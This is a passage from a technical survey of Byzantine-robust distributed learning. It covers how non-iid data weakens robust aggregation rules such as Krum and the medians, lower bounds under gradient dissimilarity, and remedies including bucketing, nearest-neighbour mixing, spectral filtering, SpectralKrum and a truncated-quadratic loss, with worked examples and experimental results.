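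Malinovsky and colleagues combine worker momentum with Muon, an optimizer popular for training large language models. Muon replaces the momentum for each weight matrix with a nearby orthogonal matrix, which makes the update equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions. In the Byzantine-robust version, the server uses a robust rule to combine the workers' momentum vectors, then orthogonalizes the result. The length of the combined vector no longer affects the size of the step, but an attacker can still influence the step's direction.

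They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and unevenly divided data. The server used a form of the geometric median, and $\beta$ was 0.9. Under an attack that adapted to the training, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for the next best optimizer, which uses only the signs of the momentum's entries. Without an attack, the two reached 88.0% and 54.3% in the same 500 steps. The attack lowered Muon's accuracy by 14 points and the other optimizer's by 13, so Muon's lead came mainly from learning faster.

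A second experiment separated the two effects by starting Muon and a comparison method from the same trained model. The comparison method scaled each weight matrix's update to a fixed length without making it orthogonal. Muon lost 0.8 points less under one attack, a difference that could be due to chance, and 1.9 points less under another.

The choice of aggregation rule made a larger difference. In another test, the attacker could try four candidate vectors against the geometric median before choosing what to send. Accuracy with Muon fell from 88.1% to 36.5%. With plain averaging, the same attack reduced accuracy to 10.0%, the level of random guessing.

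## How does non-iid data break the separation?

Momentum and running sums help separate Byzantine workers from honest ones when data is iid, because only a Byzantine worker's gradients keep deviating from the honest mean in the same direction. When workers hold different kinds of data, every honest worker's gradients do this too.

### The part of the spread that larger batches leave

Let $g_i$ be worker $i$'s expected gradient on its own data, and let $g$ now be the average of these over the honest workers. An honest gradient's error is the sum of two parts:

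$$v_i - g = (v_i - g_i) + (g_i - g).$$

The first part is sampling noise, with mean zero. The second is fixed at any given model, so the cross term vanishes on average. Over the $n-f$ honest workers, the average squared distance from $g$ is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b} \;+\; \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|g_i-g\|^2 ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the sampling variance within a worker's own data. The batch size $b$ appears only in the first term. The second term is the gradient dissimilarity, which $G^2$ bounds.

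In the running example, the total variance is 100 and $\|g\| = 1$. Sorting the data by class turned differences between classes, which accounted for 1% of the variance, into differences between workers. The table adds a case in which these differences account for half the variance, and gives an honest gradient's typical distance from $g$.

| Batch size $b$ | Random split | Sorted, classes account for 1% | Sorted, classes account for 50% |
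|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.23 | 7.21 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 7.08 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 7.07 |

(The first column ignores the small offset that a random split leaves.)

In the last column, a hundred times as much computation reduces the distance by 2%. The reversed gradient $-g$, at distance 2, is closer to $g$ than a typical honest gradient is at every batch size. The robustness coefficient can't guarantee a downhill step here either, because that guarantee requires $\kappa$ times the honest variance to be below $\|g\|^2$. With a variance of at least 50, $\kappa$ would have to be below 0.02, but no rule can have a coefficient below 0.33 when four of 20 workers are Byzantine.

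### Why momentum and memory don't help here

Worker momentum moves each worker's vector towards $g_i$ rather than $g$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $b=25$, it reduces the sampling part of the squared distance from 2 to about 0.1 but does not change the other 50. The typical distance therefore falls only from 7.21 to 7.08. Increasing the batch size to 475 would have the same effect.

Ruan and colleagues tested this by training a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, no attackers and several robust rules, including Krum-type filters and medians. They varied how unevenly the classes were split across workers and how noisy the batches were. The robust rules did worse than plain averaging in both settings below, and momentum removed the gap caused by noise but not the gap caused by differences between workers. With a nearly even split and $b=1$, the rules did much worse than averaging when trained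 without momentum, but about as well when trained with it. With an uneven split and $b=64$, all the rules did noticeably worse than averaging, and momentum made a negligible difference.

A filter that accumulates gradients, such as Alistarh and colleagues' filter, may even exclude honest workers, because a lasting offset adds up faster than noise. In the 1% example with $b=25$, the accumulated offset overtakes the accumulated noise after about four steps, although the filter's conservative thresholds would delay the exclusion. The server could let the allowed difference between sums grow in proportion to the number of steps, but then an attacker could add a constant offset within that allowance at every step and never be excluded.

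### Label skew

The most studied kind of non-iid data is label skew, in which each worker holds examples of only a few classes. Its effect can be calculated exactly for the bias parameters in a classifier's output layer. A network that recognises the ten digits usually has one such bias per digit, which raises or lowers that digit's score for every image. With the standard cross-entropy loss, an image's gradient for a digit's bias is the probability the model gives that digit, minus 1 if the image shows that digit.

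Suppose that an untrained model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. A worker that holds only threes has a gradient of −0.9 for the three and 0.1 for each of the other digits. Every three produces these same numbers, so the worker has no sampling noise in these ten coordinates at any batch size. If each digit has the same number of workers, then:

- two workers with the same digit are at distance 0 from each other,
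- two workers with different digits are at distance 1.41,
- every worker is at distance 0.95 from the average, which is zero in all ten coordinates.

The honest gradients form ten tight clusters with nothing at the centre. This arrangement resembles the shell that high-dimensional noise produces, except that each worker's gradient stays in the same place from step to step while the model changes slowly.

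An honest worker with rare data looks like an outlier. Suppose that 19 workers hold an even mix of the digits 0 to 8 and one worker holds all the nines. In the same ten coordinates, that worker's expected gradient is 1.05 away from the other workers' expected gradients. The other workers' gradients are typically 0.27 apart at $b=25$, and only 0.027 apart at $b=2{,}500$. Larger batches therefore make this honest worker easier to filter out. If a filter removes its gradient at every step, the model never trains on a nine.

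### Krum without an attacker

Krum returns a single worker's gradient, which is a poor summary when no worker's data represent the whole. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show this with workers that each hold 1 or −1, in almost equal proportions. For example, six of 11 honest workers could hold −1 and the other five 1. The model is a single number $\theta$, and a worker holding $z$ has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$ and the gradient $\theta-z$.

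If the server prepares for $f=2$ attackers, each Krum score sums the squared distances to the seven nearest neighbours. A worker in the group of six has five neighbours at distance 0 and two at distance 2, for a score of 8. A worker in the group of five has four at distance 0 and three at distance 2, for a score of 12. These distances do not depend on $\theta$, so Krum selects from the group of six at every step, and the other five workers have no influence on the model. Training ends at $\theta=-1$, where the average loss over all 11 workers is 0.91, compared with 0.50 at the best model, $\theta=-0.09$.

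The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median also give −1, the majority's value. So does VBOR, which discards all five minority gradients because they lie just over one standard deviation from the mean, while the other six lie just under. FABA and Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$ discard only two of the five minority gradients and give −0.33.

Larger batches are harmful here because they make Krum's choice more consistent. With very noisy gradients, Krum would sometimes select a worker from the smaller group, giving those workers some influence, but it never does so when the gradients are exact.

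### Experiments on sorted digits

Karimireddy and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training a small convolutional network on MNIST. For the non-iid tests, they sorted the images by digit and cut the sorted list into equal pieces, one per honest worker. Each worker used $b=32$ and no momentum.

The first test had no Byzantine workers. The number of workers is 20 in the paper's text but 24 in its appendix. Karimireddy and colleagues also made each digit about half as common as the one before, so the most common had 500 times as many examples as the rarest. With 24 workers, about 12 would hold the most common digit, six the next, and three the third, while the last three would share the other seven.

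The second test used 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and data in which every digit was equally common. The attackers used the mimic attack, in which every Byzantine worker copies the gradient of one honest worker. They choose that worker by finding the direction in which honest gradients vary most during roughly the first epoch and picking a worker whose gradients lie far along it.

The table gives test accuracy in both tests. The first ran for 4,500 steps and the second for 600, so accuracies are not comparable across the two.

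| Rule | No attackers, iid | No attackers, sorted | Mimic, iid | Mimic, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 93.16% | 91.53% |

Without attackers, plain averaging lost almost no accuracy on the sorted data, so the data were learnable. The 80–90% accuracy of Krum and the medians overstates how well they worked, because the three most common digits made up about 87% of the test images, which were as unevenly distributed as the training images. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that models trained with these rules learned only the two or three most common digits.

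The mimic attack was very effective on sorted data, although the Byzantine workers sent only copies of one honest worker's gradient. With 20 honest workers and equally common digits, about two hold each digit. Krum sums each gradient's squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours and selects the gradient with the lowest total. In the ten bias coordinates at the start of training, the copied gradient has six neighbours at distance 0 (the five Byzantine copies and the other honest worker with that digit) and 12 at a squared distance of 2, for a score of 24. A gradient for any other digit has one neighbour at distance 0 and 17 at a squared distance of 2, for a score of 34, so Krum selects a gradient for the copied digit. In a plain average, the attack only raises the copied worker's weight from 5% to 24%.

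A single attacker with a different strategy can still control averaging completely, so these results don't show that it is safer. Centred clipping's good results also need caution, because its clipping radius of 10 may have been too large to shorten most gradients, in which case it acted much like a plain average in these tests.

In a further test, the Byzantine workers computed gradients correctly but on wrong labels, treating a 0 as a 9, a 1 as an 8, and so on. Krum selected a Byzantine worker almost every time, probably because the Byzantine workers had access to the whole data set, while each honest worker held one or two digits. A gradient computed on all the digits lies near the empty centre between the clusters. In the bias coordinates, its squared distance from each honest gradient is 0.9, compared with 2 between the gradients of honest workers with different digits.

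### Unusual data or an attack?

If a worker's gradients differ from everyone else's, the worker may be attacking or may hold valuable data that no other worker has. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the server cannot distinguish the two cases, and they prove that this leaves an error no filter can avoid.

For example, take 20 workers, four of them Byzantine. Let worker $i$ have the loss $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - z_i\|^2$, which is lowest at $z_i$. Sixteen workers have $z_i = 0$ and four have $z_i = z$. Consider two cases:

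- The four workers with $z$ are Byzantine. They follow the procedure exactly, but on invented data. The honest workers' average gradient is $\mu\theta$.
- The four workers with $z$ are honest, and four of the other sixteen are Byzantine. The honest average gradient is $\mu(\theta - z/4)$.

Every worker sends the same vectors in both cases, at every step. The two average gradients differ by $\mu z/4$, so whatever model the server ends with, at least one of them has a length of $\mu\|z\|/8$ or more. In the second case, the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean is $\tfrac{3}{16}\mu^2\|z\|^2$. If a uniform bound $G^2$ limits this quantity, the attackers can choose $z$ so that it equals $G^2$. The squared gradient at the final model is then at least $G^2/12$ in one of the two cases. The same calculation for any $n$ and $f$ gives

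$$\|\nabla \mathcal L(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the honest workers' average loss and $\hat\theta$ the final model. A server that chooses at random has the same limit on average.

The factor $f/(n-2f)$ also appeared in the limit for iid data, but there it multiplied the sampling variance, which larger batches reduce. Larger batches would not help in this example because the workers send exact gradients, and the workers' records do not help because each worker behaves consistently. In the table's 50% case, $G^2$ is at least 50, so no algorithm can guarantee a final gradient shorter than about 2 for all problems with that bound. The gradient of the example's model is already below this limit, with length 1.

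### Why a uniform bound fails for least squares

The floor relies on the assumption that one number $G$ bounds the differences between workers at every possible model. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption is false even for least squares.

Their example has two honest workers with one data point each, and a model with a single slope $\theta$ and loss $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$. The first worker has $x=1$, $y=0$, so its gradient is $\theta$. The second has $x=0$, $y=1$, so its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is $\theta/2$, and the average squared distance from it is $\theta^2/4$. This grows without limit as $\theta$ does, so no finite $G$ bounds it.

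The differences grow because the two losses have different curvature. In this example, the average squared distance always equals the squared length of the average gradient. A bound that grows with $\|g\|^2$ can therefore cover it:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|g_i-g\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|g\|^2 .$$

This is $(G,B)$-dissimilarity, and the example satisfies it with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

Allouah and colleagues give values of $G$ and $B$ that are valid for many convex problems. $G^2$ is twice the workers' average squared gradient norm at the best common model. $B^2$ is $2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any worker's loss and $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the average loss. This $B^2$ is at least 1 because $L_{\max}$ is at least $\mu$. If all the workers' losses have the same shape, the true $B$ can be 0, so the formula may greatly overstate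 how much the workers differ.

They also ran a least-squares regression with seven honest workers, each holding a single distinct data point, and three Byzantine workers. Training succeeded under four known attacks, including mimic. A theory based on a uniform $G$ could not explain this success. (The server combined a coordinate-wise trimmed mean with neighbour mixing, which the next section describes.)

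### How many Byzantine workers are too many

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any accuracy under $(G,B)$-dissimilarity unless

$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

When this holds, the largest error that an algorithm must allow for is at least

$$\|\nabla \mathcal L(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

When $B=0$, these become the usual limit of one half and the floor derived above. The table shows the consequences for a cluster of 20.

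| $B^2$ | Byzantine fraction must be below | Most Byzantine workers out of 20 | Floor with four Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9 | $0.083\,G^2$ |
| 1 | 33% | 6 | $0.125\,G^2$ |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | $0.25\,G^2$ |
| 2.9 | 20.4% | 4 | $2.5\,G^2$ |
| 3 | 20% | 3 | No guarantee |
| 8 | 10% | 1 | No guarantee |

Four attackers can defeat 16 honest workers because most of the honest workers may have no information about the parameter under attack. Suppose a language model has a parameter that matters only for one rare word, and only four honest workers have text containing that word. The other 12 honest workers then have a gradient of zero for that parameter. The four with the word push the parameter towards one value, and the four attackers push it towards another. The server receives 12 zeros and two conflicting groups of four gradients, so it cannot tell which group is honest.

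The limit follows from this example. Of the 16 honest gradients, four equal some vector $u$ and twelve are zero. Their average is $u/4$, and their average squared distance from it is $\tfrac{3}{16}\|u\|^2$, which is three times the squared length of the average. The honest workers therefore satisfy the dissimilarity bound with $G=0$ and $B^2=3$, whichever group is honest. The two groups' preferred values can be as far apart as the attackers like, so no accuracy guarantee is possible. For general $n$ and $f$, the same calculation gives $B^2 = (n-2f)/f$, or equivalently $f/n = 1/(2+B^2)$. The published proof is similar but gives the uninformed workers slightly curved losses.

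Allouah and colleagues compared this limit with a test on MNIST in which each worker held images of a single digit. They trained a logistic regression with neighbour mixing and four rules, including Krum and the geometric median. All four consistently failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, which corresponds to the limit for $B^2=2$. The test agrees with the theorem that failure can occur well below one half, but it cannot confirm the exact limit, because the theorem concerns the worst problem with a given $B$ and the tested rules might fail at a smaller Byzantine fraction than the best possible algorithm could tolerate.

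### Are the limits tight for noisy gradients?

In the theorems of Allouah and colleagues, workers send exact gradients. Ruan and colleagues extend the analysis to random batches and rules with a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. As training continues, the average squared gradient falls to at most the order of

$$\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2/b + G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ without momentum,}\qquad \frac{\kappa\,G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ with momentum.}$$

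(A misprint swaps $G$ and $B$ in a summary formula in the paper, but the theorems have them in the right places.) Both results require $\kappa B^2$ to be below 1 by some margin.

Substituting the smallest possible coefficient, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, into the second formula gives $fG^2/(n-(2+B^2)f)$, which is four times the limit of Allouah and colleagues. The condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ becomes $f/n < 1/(2+B^2)$. With the best possible rule, momentum therefore reduces the guaranteed error for random batches to the same order as the limit for exact gradients.

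Ordinary filters have larger coefficients and tolerate much less dissimilarity. For 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, the condition requires $B^2$ below 0.13 with the upper bound on Krum's coefficient (7.77) and below 0.39 with the upper bound on Multi-Krum's (2.58). Even if Krum's true coefficient equalled its lower bound of 1.29, $B^2$ would have to be below 0.78. Small differences in $\kappa$ between rules also have large effects near the limit. At $B^2=2$, raising $\kappa$ from 0.33 to 0.45 raises the remaining error from $G^2$ to $4.5\,G^2$.

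Ruan and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both formulas, up to constants. For any permitted $\kappa$, they construct an aggregation rule that makes the largest error $\kappa$ allows, in a consistent direction, at every step. This proves that no better bound can be derived from $\kappa$ alone, but a particular filter, such as Krum, may still do better than the constructed rule.

In experiments with four Byzantine workers out of 17, unevenly split data and $b=1$, momentum reduced the error under all three attacks tested, but the error remained higher than when averaging only the honest workers. The same was true for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

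### Dissimilarity during training

All these results take $G$ and $B$ as fixed. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, instead derive the differences between workers' batch gradients from a model of the data. In the linear case, each honest worker has its own true coefficients, and its outputs are a linear function of its inputs plus noise. Workers draw fresh examples at every step. The average squared difference over a training run then has three parts:

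1. A constant part, proportional to the average squared distance between workers' true coefficients. It remains however many examples they use.
2. A part from noise in the outputs, which shrinks as $1/b$ and grows with the number of coefficients.
3. A part proportional to the squared gradient of the average loss, with a factor of order $1/b$. It is large while the model is far from a solution and fades as training proceeds.

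The third part arises because workers' batches contain different inputs, which matters more when the model's predictions are far off. With a single normally distributed input of variance 1, this part's factor is $2/b$. If $b$ is 25 and the model starts at a distance of 10 from a worker's true coefficient, this part adds 32 to that worker's squared error, compared with 0.32 at a distance of 1.

The factor in the third part plays the role of $B^2$, so Toso and colleagues conclude that a large enough batch can replace the condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$. They prove convergence for any fixed $\kappa$ once $b$ exceeds an explicit threshold. They derive a similar result for nonlinear regression under further assumptions, including that the loss is nearly minimal wherever the gradient is small.

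This does not contradict the limit of Allouah and colleagues, because the data model excludes the cases that produce it. Toso and colleagues assume that all inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance on every worker. All workers' expected losses then have the same curvature, so the differences between their expected gradients do not change with the model parameters. A uniform $G$ is therefore valid, and the true $B$ is zero. In the two-worker example, by contrast, one worker's input was always 1 and the other's was always 0, so their curvatures differ at every batch size. The analysis also leaves out fixed local data sets, which workers reuse from step to step in most real training.

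The constant part can disappear if one model fits every worker's data. In the digit example, a model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99 has bias gradients about 0.01 long, compared with 0.95 at the start, so the clusters shrink towards a single point. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach an exact optimum despite Byzantine workers if $G=0$ and $B^2 < 1/(60c\alpha)$, where $c$ is the constant in the rule's error limit. With $c=1$ and 20% Byzantine workers, $B^2$ would have to be below 0.083. When they trained networks of different widths on MNIST, $B^2$ was smaller for wider networks.

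## What can restore robustness on non-iid data?

On non-iid data, the average of the honest gradients may be far from every worker's gradient, so a rule that returns a typical gradient can estimate that average poorly. The simplest remedy is to average some of the workers' vectors together before filtering.

### Bucketing

In the method Karimireddy and colleagues call bucketing, the server shuffles the $n$ received vectors at each step, splits them into groups of $s$, averages each group and passes the averages to an existing rule such as Krum. If two groups contain only honest vectors, the expected squared distance between their averages is $1/s$ of that between two single honest vectors. However, one Byzantine vector corrupts its group's average, so the fraction of contaminated averages can be up to $s$ times the original fraction of Byzantine vectors.

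If 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, are randomly shuffled into groups of two, the server receives ten averages. With probability 18/19, the attackers land in different groups, so 20% of Krum's inputs are contaminated instead of 10%, but the squared distances between clean inputs are halved on average.

Suppose nine honest workers send 1 and nine send −1, so the honest average is 0. Two attackers use the mimic attack and copy a worker that sends 1. Without bucketing, Krum outputs 1 at every step, because 11 of the 20 vectors equal 1. With bucketing, about half the groups pair a 1 with a −1 and average to 0. Across all possible pairings, Krum outputs 0 in 78% of cases and 1 in the other 22%. The server reshuffles at every step, so Krum's output averages about 0.22 over many steps.

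Bucketing also improves Krum's robustness coefficient, lowering the upper bound on its squared error from 6.6 to about 3.9 times the honest variance. For Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$, however, the tighter bound derived earlier rises from 0.90 to about 1.4. Bucketing therefore helps rules whose error stays large even when there are few attackers, but may harm rules that already average most of the vectors.

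Karimireddy and colleagues choose $s$ by dividing the largest Byzantine fraction that a rule tolerates by the actual fraction and rounding down. In their analysis, Krum tolerates just under a quarter, so $s=2$ when 10% of workers are Byzantine, as in the example. The expected squared error is then of order $\alpha\rho^2$, which meets the bound that the earlier momentum theorems required and Krum alone did not satisfy. With four Byzantine workers out of 20, the formula gives $s=1$, so it has no effect.

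They repeated their tests on sorted digits with groups of two. The table gives test accuracy without and with bucketing.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

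Krum still does badly under the mimic attack. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, up to five of the 13 groups can be contaminated, well above the quarter that the theorem allows.

Bucketing adds almost no computation, but it reduces the number of attackers the system can tolerate. Krum needs at least $2f+3$ inputs to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones, so it can tolerate up to eight Byzantine workers out of 20, but at most three contaminated groups if those workers are combined into ten groups.

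### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object that random groups reduce the variance only on average, and that an unlucky shuffle can leave the server worse off. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which is deterministic. The server replaces each received vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies an existing aggregation rule.

In the same example, a worker that sent 1 has 11 ones and seven minus ones among its 18 nearest values, so its mixed value is 0.22. A worker that sent −1 has nine of each, so its mixed value is 0. Krum now outputs 0.22 at every step. Bucketing gives the same output on average, but its individual outputs are exactly right in most steps and completely wrong in about one step out of five.

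Mixing works because an honest worker's neighbourhood is the same size as the honest group. If $q$ Byzantine vectors are in it, $q$ honest vectors must be outside, and every Byzantine vector inside is at least as close as the honest ones left out. The mixed vector differs from the honest average only through these $q\le f$ swaps, each with weight $1/(n-f)$. Averaged over the honest workers, the squared distance between a mixed vector and the original honest average is therefore at most

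$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,V,$$

where $V$ is the honest variance before mixing. This covers both the remaining variance and any shift of the centre. With 100 workers, four of them Byzantine, the factor is one third. If the rule that follows has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

$\kappa'$ goes to zero in proportion to the Byzantine fraction, even for Krum, whose own coefficient does not go to zero. No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the smallest possible coefficient is $f/(n-2f)$.

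The constant is large, though. With four Byzantine workers out of 20, the factor $8f/(n-f)$ is 2, and the upper bound for Krum rises from 7.77 to 17.5. Under the formula, $\kappa'$ can be smaller than $\kappa$ only if the Byzantine fraction is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$. This threshold is about 10% for Krum and at most one ninth for any rule.

The experiments went well beyond this range. Allouah and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, using $b=25$ and momentum with $\beta=0.9$. They simulated label skew in a standard way, dividing the data using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.1, which gives most workers examples of only a few digits. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks: "A Little Is Enough", "Fall of Empires", reversed gradients, false labels and mimic. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$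 smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Training without attackers reached 98.0%. Mixing improved the worst case for every rule, but it did not improve every result. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% without mixing and 81.3% with it. All these figures are the highest accuracy at any point in training, so the final accuracy may be lower.

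The comparison also put bucketing at a disadvantage, because with groups of two, four attackers can contaminate four of nine groups, close to the limit of one half for any rule. On CIFAR-10, with only two Byzantine workers out of 17, mixing still did much better than bucketing under "A Little Is Enough", but both methods trained well under false labels.

The worst-case coefficient is a poor predictor of these results, as the trimmed mean shows. Its coefficient already shrinks in proportion to the Byzantine fraction, so in theory mixing should help little, yet its worst accuracy rose from 27.5% to 79.0% with mixing. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the gain.

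Mixing takes time of order $dn^2$, like Krum, because the server must compute all pairwise distances.

### Looking for directions of unusually large variance

Bucketing and mixing still rely on a distance-based rule for the final choice. Data and Diggavi instead use a test from a robust mean estimation method that Steinhardt and colleagues published in 2018. The server looks for a direction in which the received vectors vary more than honest vectors should.

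Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the vectors are Byzantine and identical, at distance $x$ from the honest average. They add $\alpha(1-\alpha)x^2$ to the variance along the line that joins them to it. If the server keeps filtering until the variance in every direction is at most $\lambda$, then any such group that remains must satisfy $\alpha(1-\alpha)x^2 \le \lambda$. It can shift the average by at most

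$$\alpha x \le \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\lambda}{1-\alpha}} .$$

A distance measures the spread over all directions together, whereas $\lambda$ only has to bound the spread in the widest one. In the earlier example of label skew, where each worker held a single digit, the honest gradients had a total variance of 0.9 in the ten bias coordinates, divided evenly over nine directions with 0.1 in each. With $\lambda=0.1$ and 20% Byzantine vectors remaining, the shift is at most 0.16. Using the total of 0.9 instead would raise this bound to 0.47.

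Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, spell out a related filter:

1. The server computes the mean of the vectors it still has, and their covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction.
2. It finds the $p$ directions with the largest variance. If even the smallest of these $p$ variances is below a threshold, it stops filtering.
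3. Otherwise, it scores each vector by how far it lies from the mean along those $p$ directions, relative to the variance there.
4. It removes each vector with a probability proportional to its score, so the highest-scoring vector always goes, and returns to step 1.

An honest worker with rare data can also create a direction of large variance. In the example where 19 workers hold the digits 0 to 8 and one holds all the nines, that worker adds 0.053 to the variance in its direction. A threshold of 0.1 would not filter out this worker, but an attacker could deviate just as far without being filtered out.

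Data and Diggavi prove convergence with up to a quarter of the workers Byzantine, or five out of 20. When workers send exact gradients, their guarantee leaves a squared error of order $G^2$. This error does not shrink with fewer attackers, although the best possible error does. With one Byzantine worker out of 20, the floor from the previous section is about $0.014\,G^2$.

Karimireddy and colleagues dismiss such filters for large models because the filters take time proportional to at least $d^2$, the time needed to write out the covariance matrix. With fewer workers than parameters, the server can find the same directions from the $n \times n$ table of dot products between the vectors, in time of order $n^2d$ plus a term that does not depend on $d$. The objection therefore applies more to implementations that write out the covariance matrix than to the filters themselves.

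### SpectralKrum

Two recent proposals return to distance but change where or how the server measures it. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, start from the idea that aggregated updates from successive rounds vary mainly in a small number of directions, even when individual workers disagree. (An update here is the change a worker makes to the model after one or two passes through its own data.) In each round, the server does the following:

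1. It takes the last 50 aggregated updates, drops those with extreme lengths, and finds the main directions in which the rest vary.
2. It projects the workers' updates onto these directions and uses Krum's scores on the projections to select $n-f-2$ workers.
3. It removes a selected update if the part outside those directions is longer than for about 98% of the stored aggregates.
4. It averages the remaining updates and stores the result for later rounds.

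The method uses a history without tracking individual workers, so it suits federated learning, where different devices take part in each round. But the threshold in step 3 comes from aggregated updates, and a single worker's update is noisier than an average, so many honest updates may fail the test. If every update fails, the server keeps only the one with the shortest outside part.

The stated settings also conflict. They specify 50 main directions, but dropping 10% of the stored updates at each end leaves 40 updates, which can define at most 40 directions. Under the rule given in the text, the server would then fall back on the coordinate-wise median in every round. The reported accuracies differ from the median's, so the code probably uses fewer directions.

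Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a small network of about 10,000 parameters. They divided the images among 100 workers, again using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, and drew ten at random in each round. The table gives the server's time per round and the accuracy with two attackers, averaged over all training rounds. In the min–max attack, the attackers' vectors stay within the normal variation of honest updates. In the adaptive attack, they imitate the main directions the server searches for. DnC-PMF is an earlier filter that also uses the directions of largest variance.

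| Rule | No attack | Reversed updates | False labels | Min–max | Adaptive | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% | 27.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 7 ms |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.9% | 50.4% | 50.8% | 51.0% | 8 ms |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% | 76 ms |
| DnC-PMF | 51.6% | 50.9% | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 167 ms |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 49.7% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 49.7% | 1,312 ms |

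SpectralKrum was far better than Krum, but Multi-Krum beat it in every column and ran in less than 1% of the time. In the paper's own results, SpectralKrum was 1.4 points behind DnC-PMF under the adaptive attack and 2.3 points behind under an attack that slowly shifts the stored history, although Tripathi and colleagues say it matched or exceeded DnC-PMF under both. It also did worse without an attack than under three of the four attacks in the table, which suggests that its results vary considerably between runs. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no consistent advantage when malicious updates stay within the main directions.

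### The truncated-quadratic loss

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, modify centred clipping. Clipping shortens a distant vector's difference from the reference point to length $\tau$ but still adds it, so a group of attackers on one side always pulls the output towards them. Wang and colleagues choose the output $v$ that minimises

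$$\sum_{i=1}^n \min\big(\|v_i-v\|^2,\;\tau^2\big).$$

Beyond distance $\tau$, a vector adds a constant to this sum and no longer pulls on $v$. The server starts from a reference point and repeatedly computes

$$v \leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\|v_i-v\|\le\tau}(v_i-v).$$

With the earlier values 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −3, a reference of 1.0 and $\tau=0.5$, one pass gives 1.025, compared with 0.94 for one pass of centred clipping. Further passes approach the honest average of 1.03.

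The worst-case guarantee is no better than the one that Wang and colleagues prove for clipping. Both rules have a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{4\alpha}{1-2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}},$$

which is 4 at 20% Byzantine workers and 79 at 40%. For comparison, the tighter bound for Multi-Krum with four Byzantine workers out of 20 was 2.58.

The guarantee also requires a value of $\tau$ that depends on the honest average and variance, which the server doesn't know. Wang and colleagues estimate both from each coordinate's median and the median distance from it. This estimate can fail under strong label skew. If every worker holds a single digit, 90% of the workers send the same value, 0.1, for each digit's bias at the start of training. The median distance is then zero in all ten coordinates, although the honest spread across them is 0.95.

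In their tests, however, the estimate worked about as well as the true value. They used 20 workers on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10. They sorted part of the data by class before dividing it among the workers, and divided the rest at random. The workers sent momentum. The six attacks were random noise, "A Little Is Enough", bit flipping, reversed and enlarged gradients, false labels, and mimic. The table shows the lowest accuracy across these attacks.

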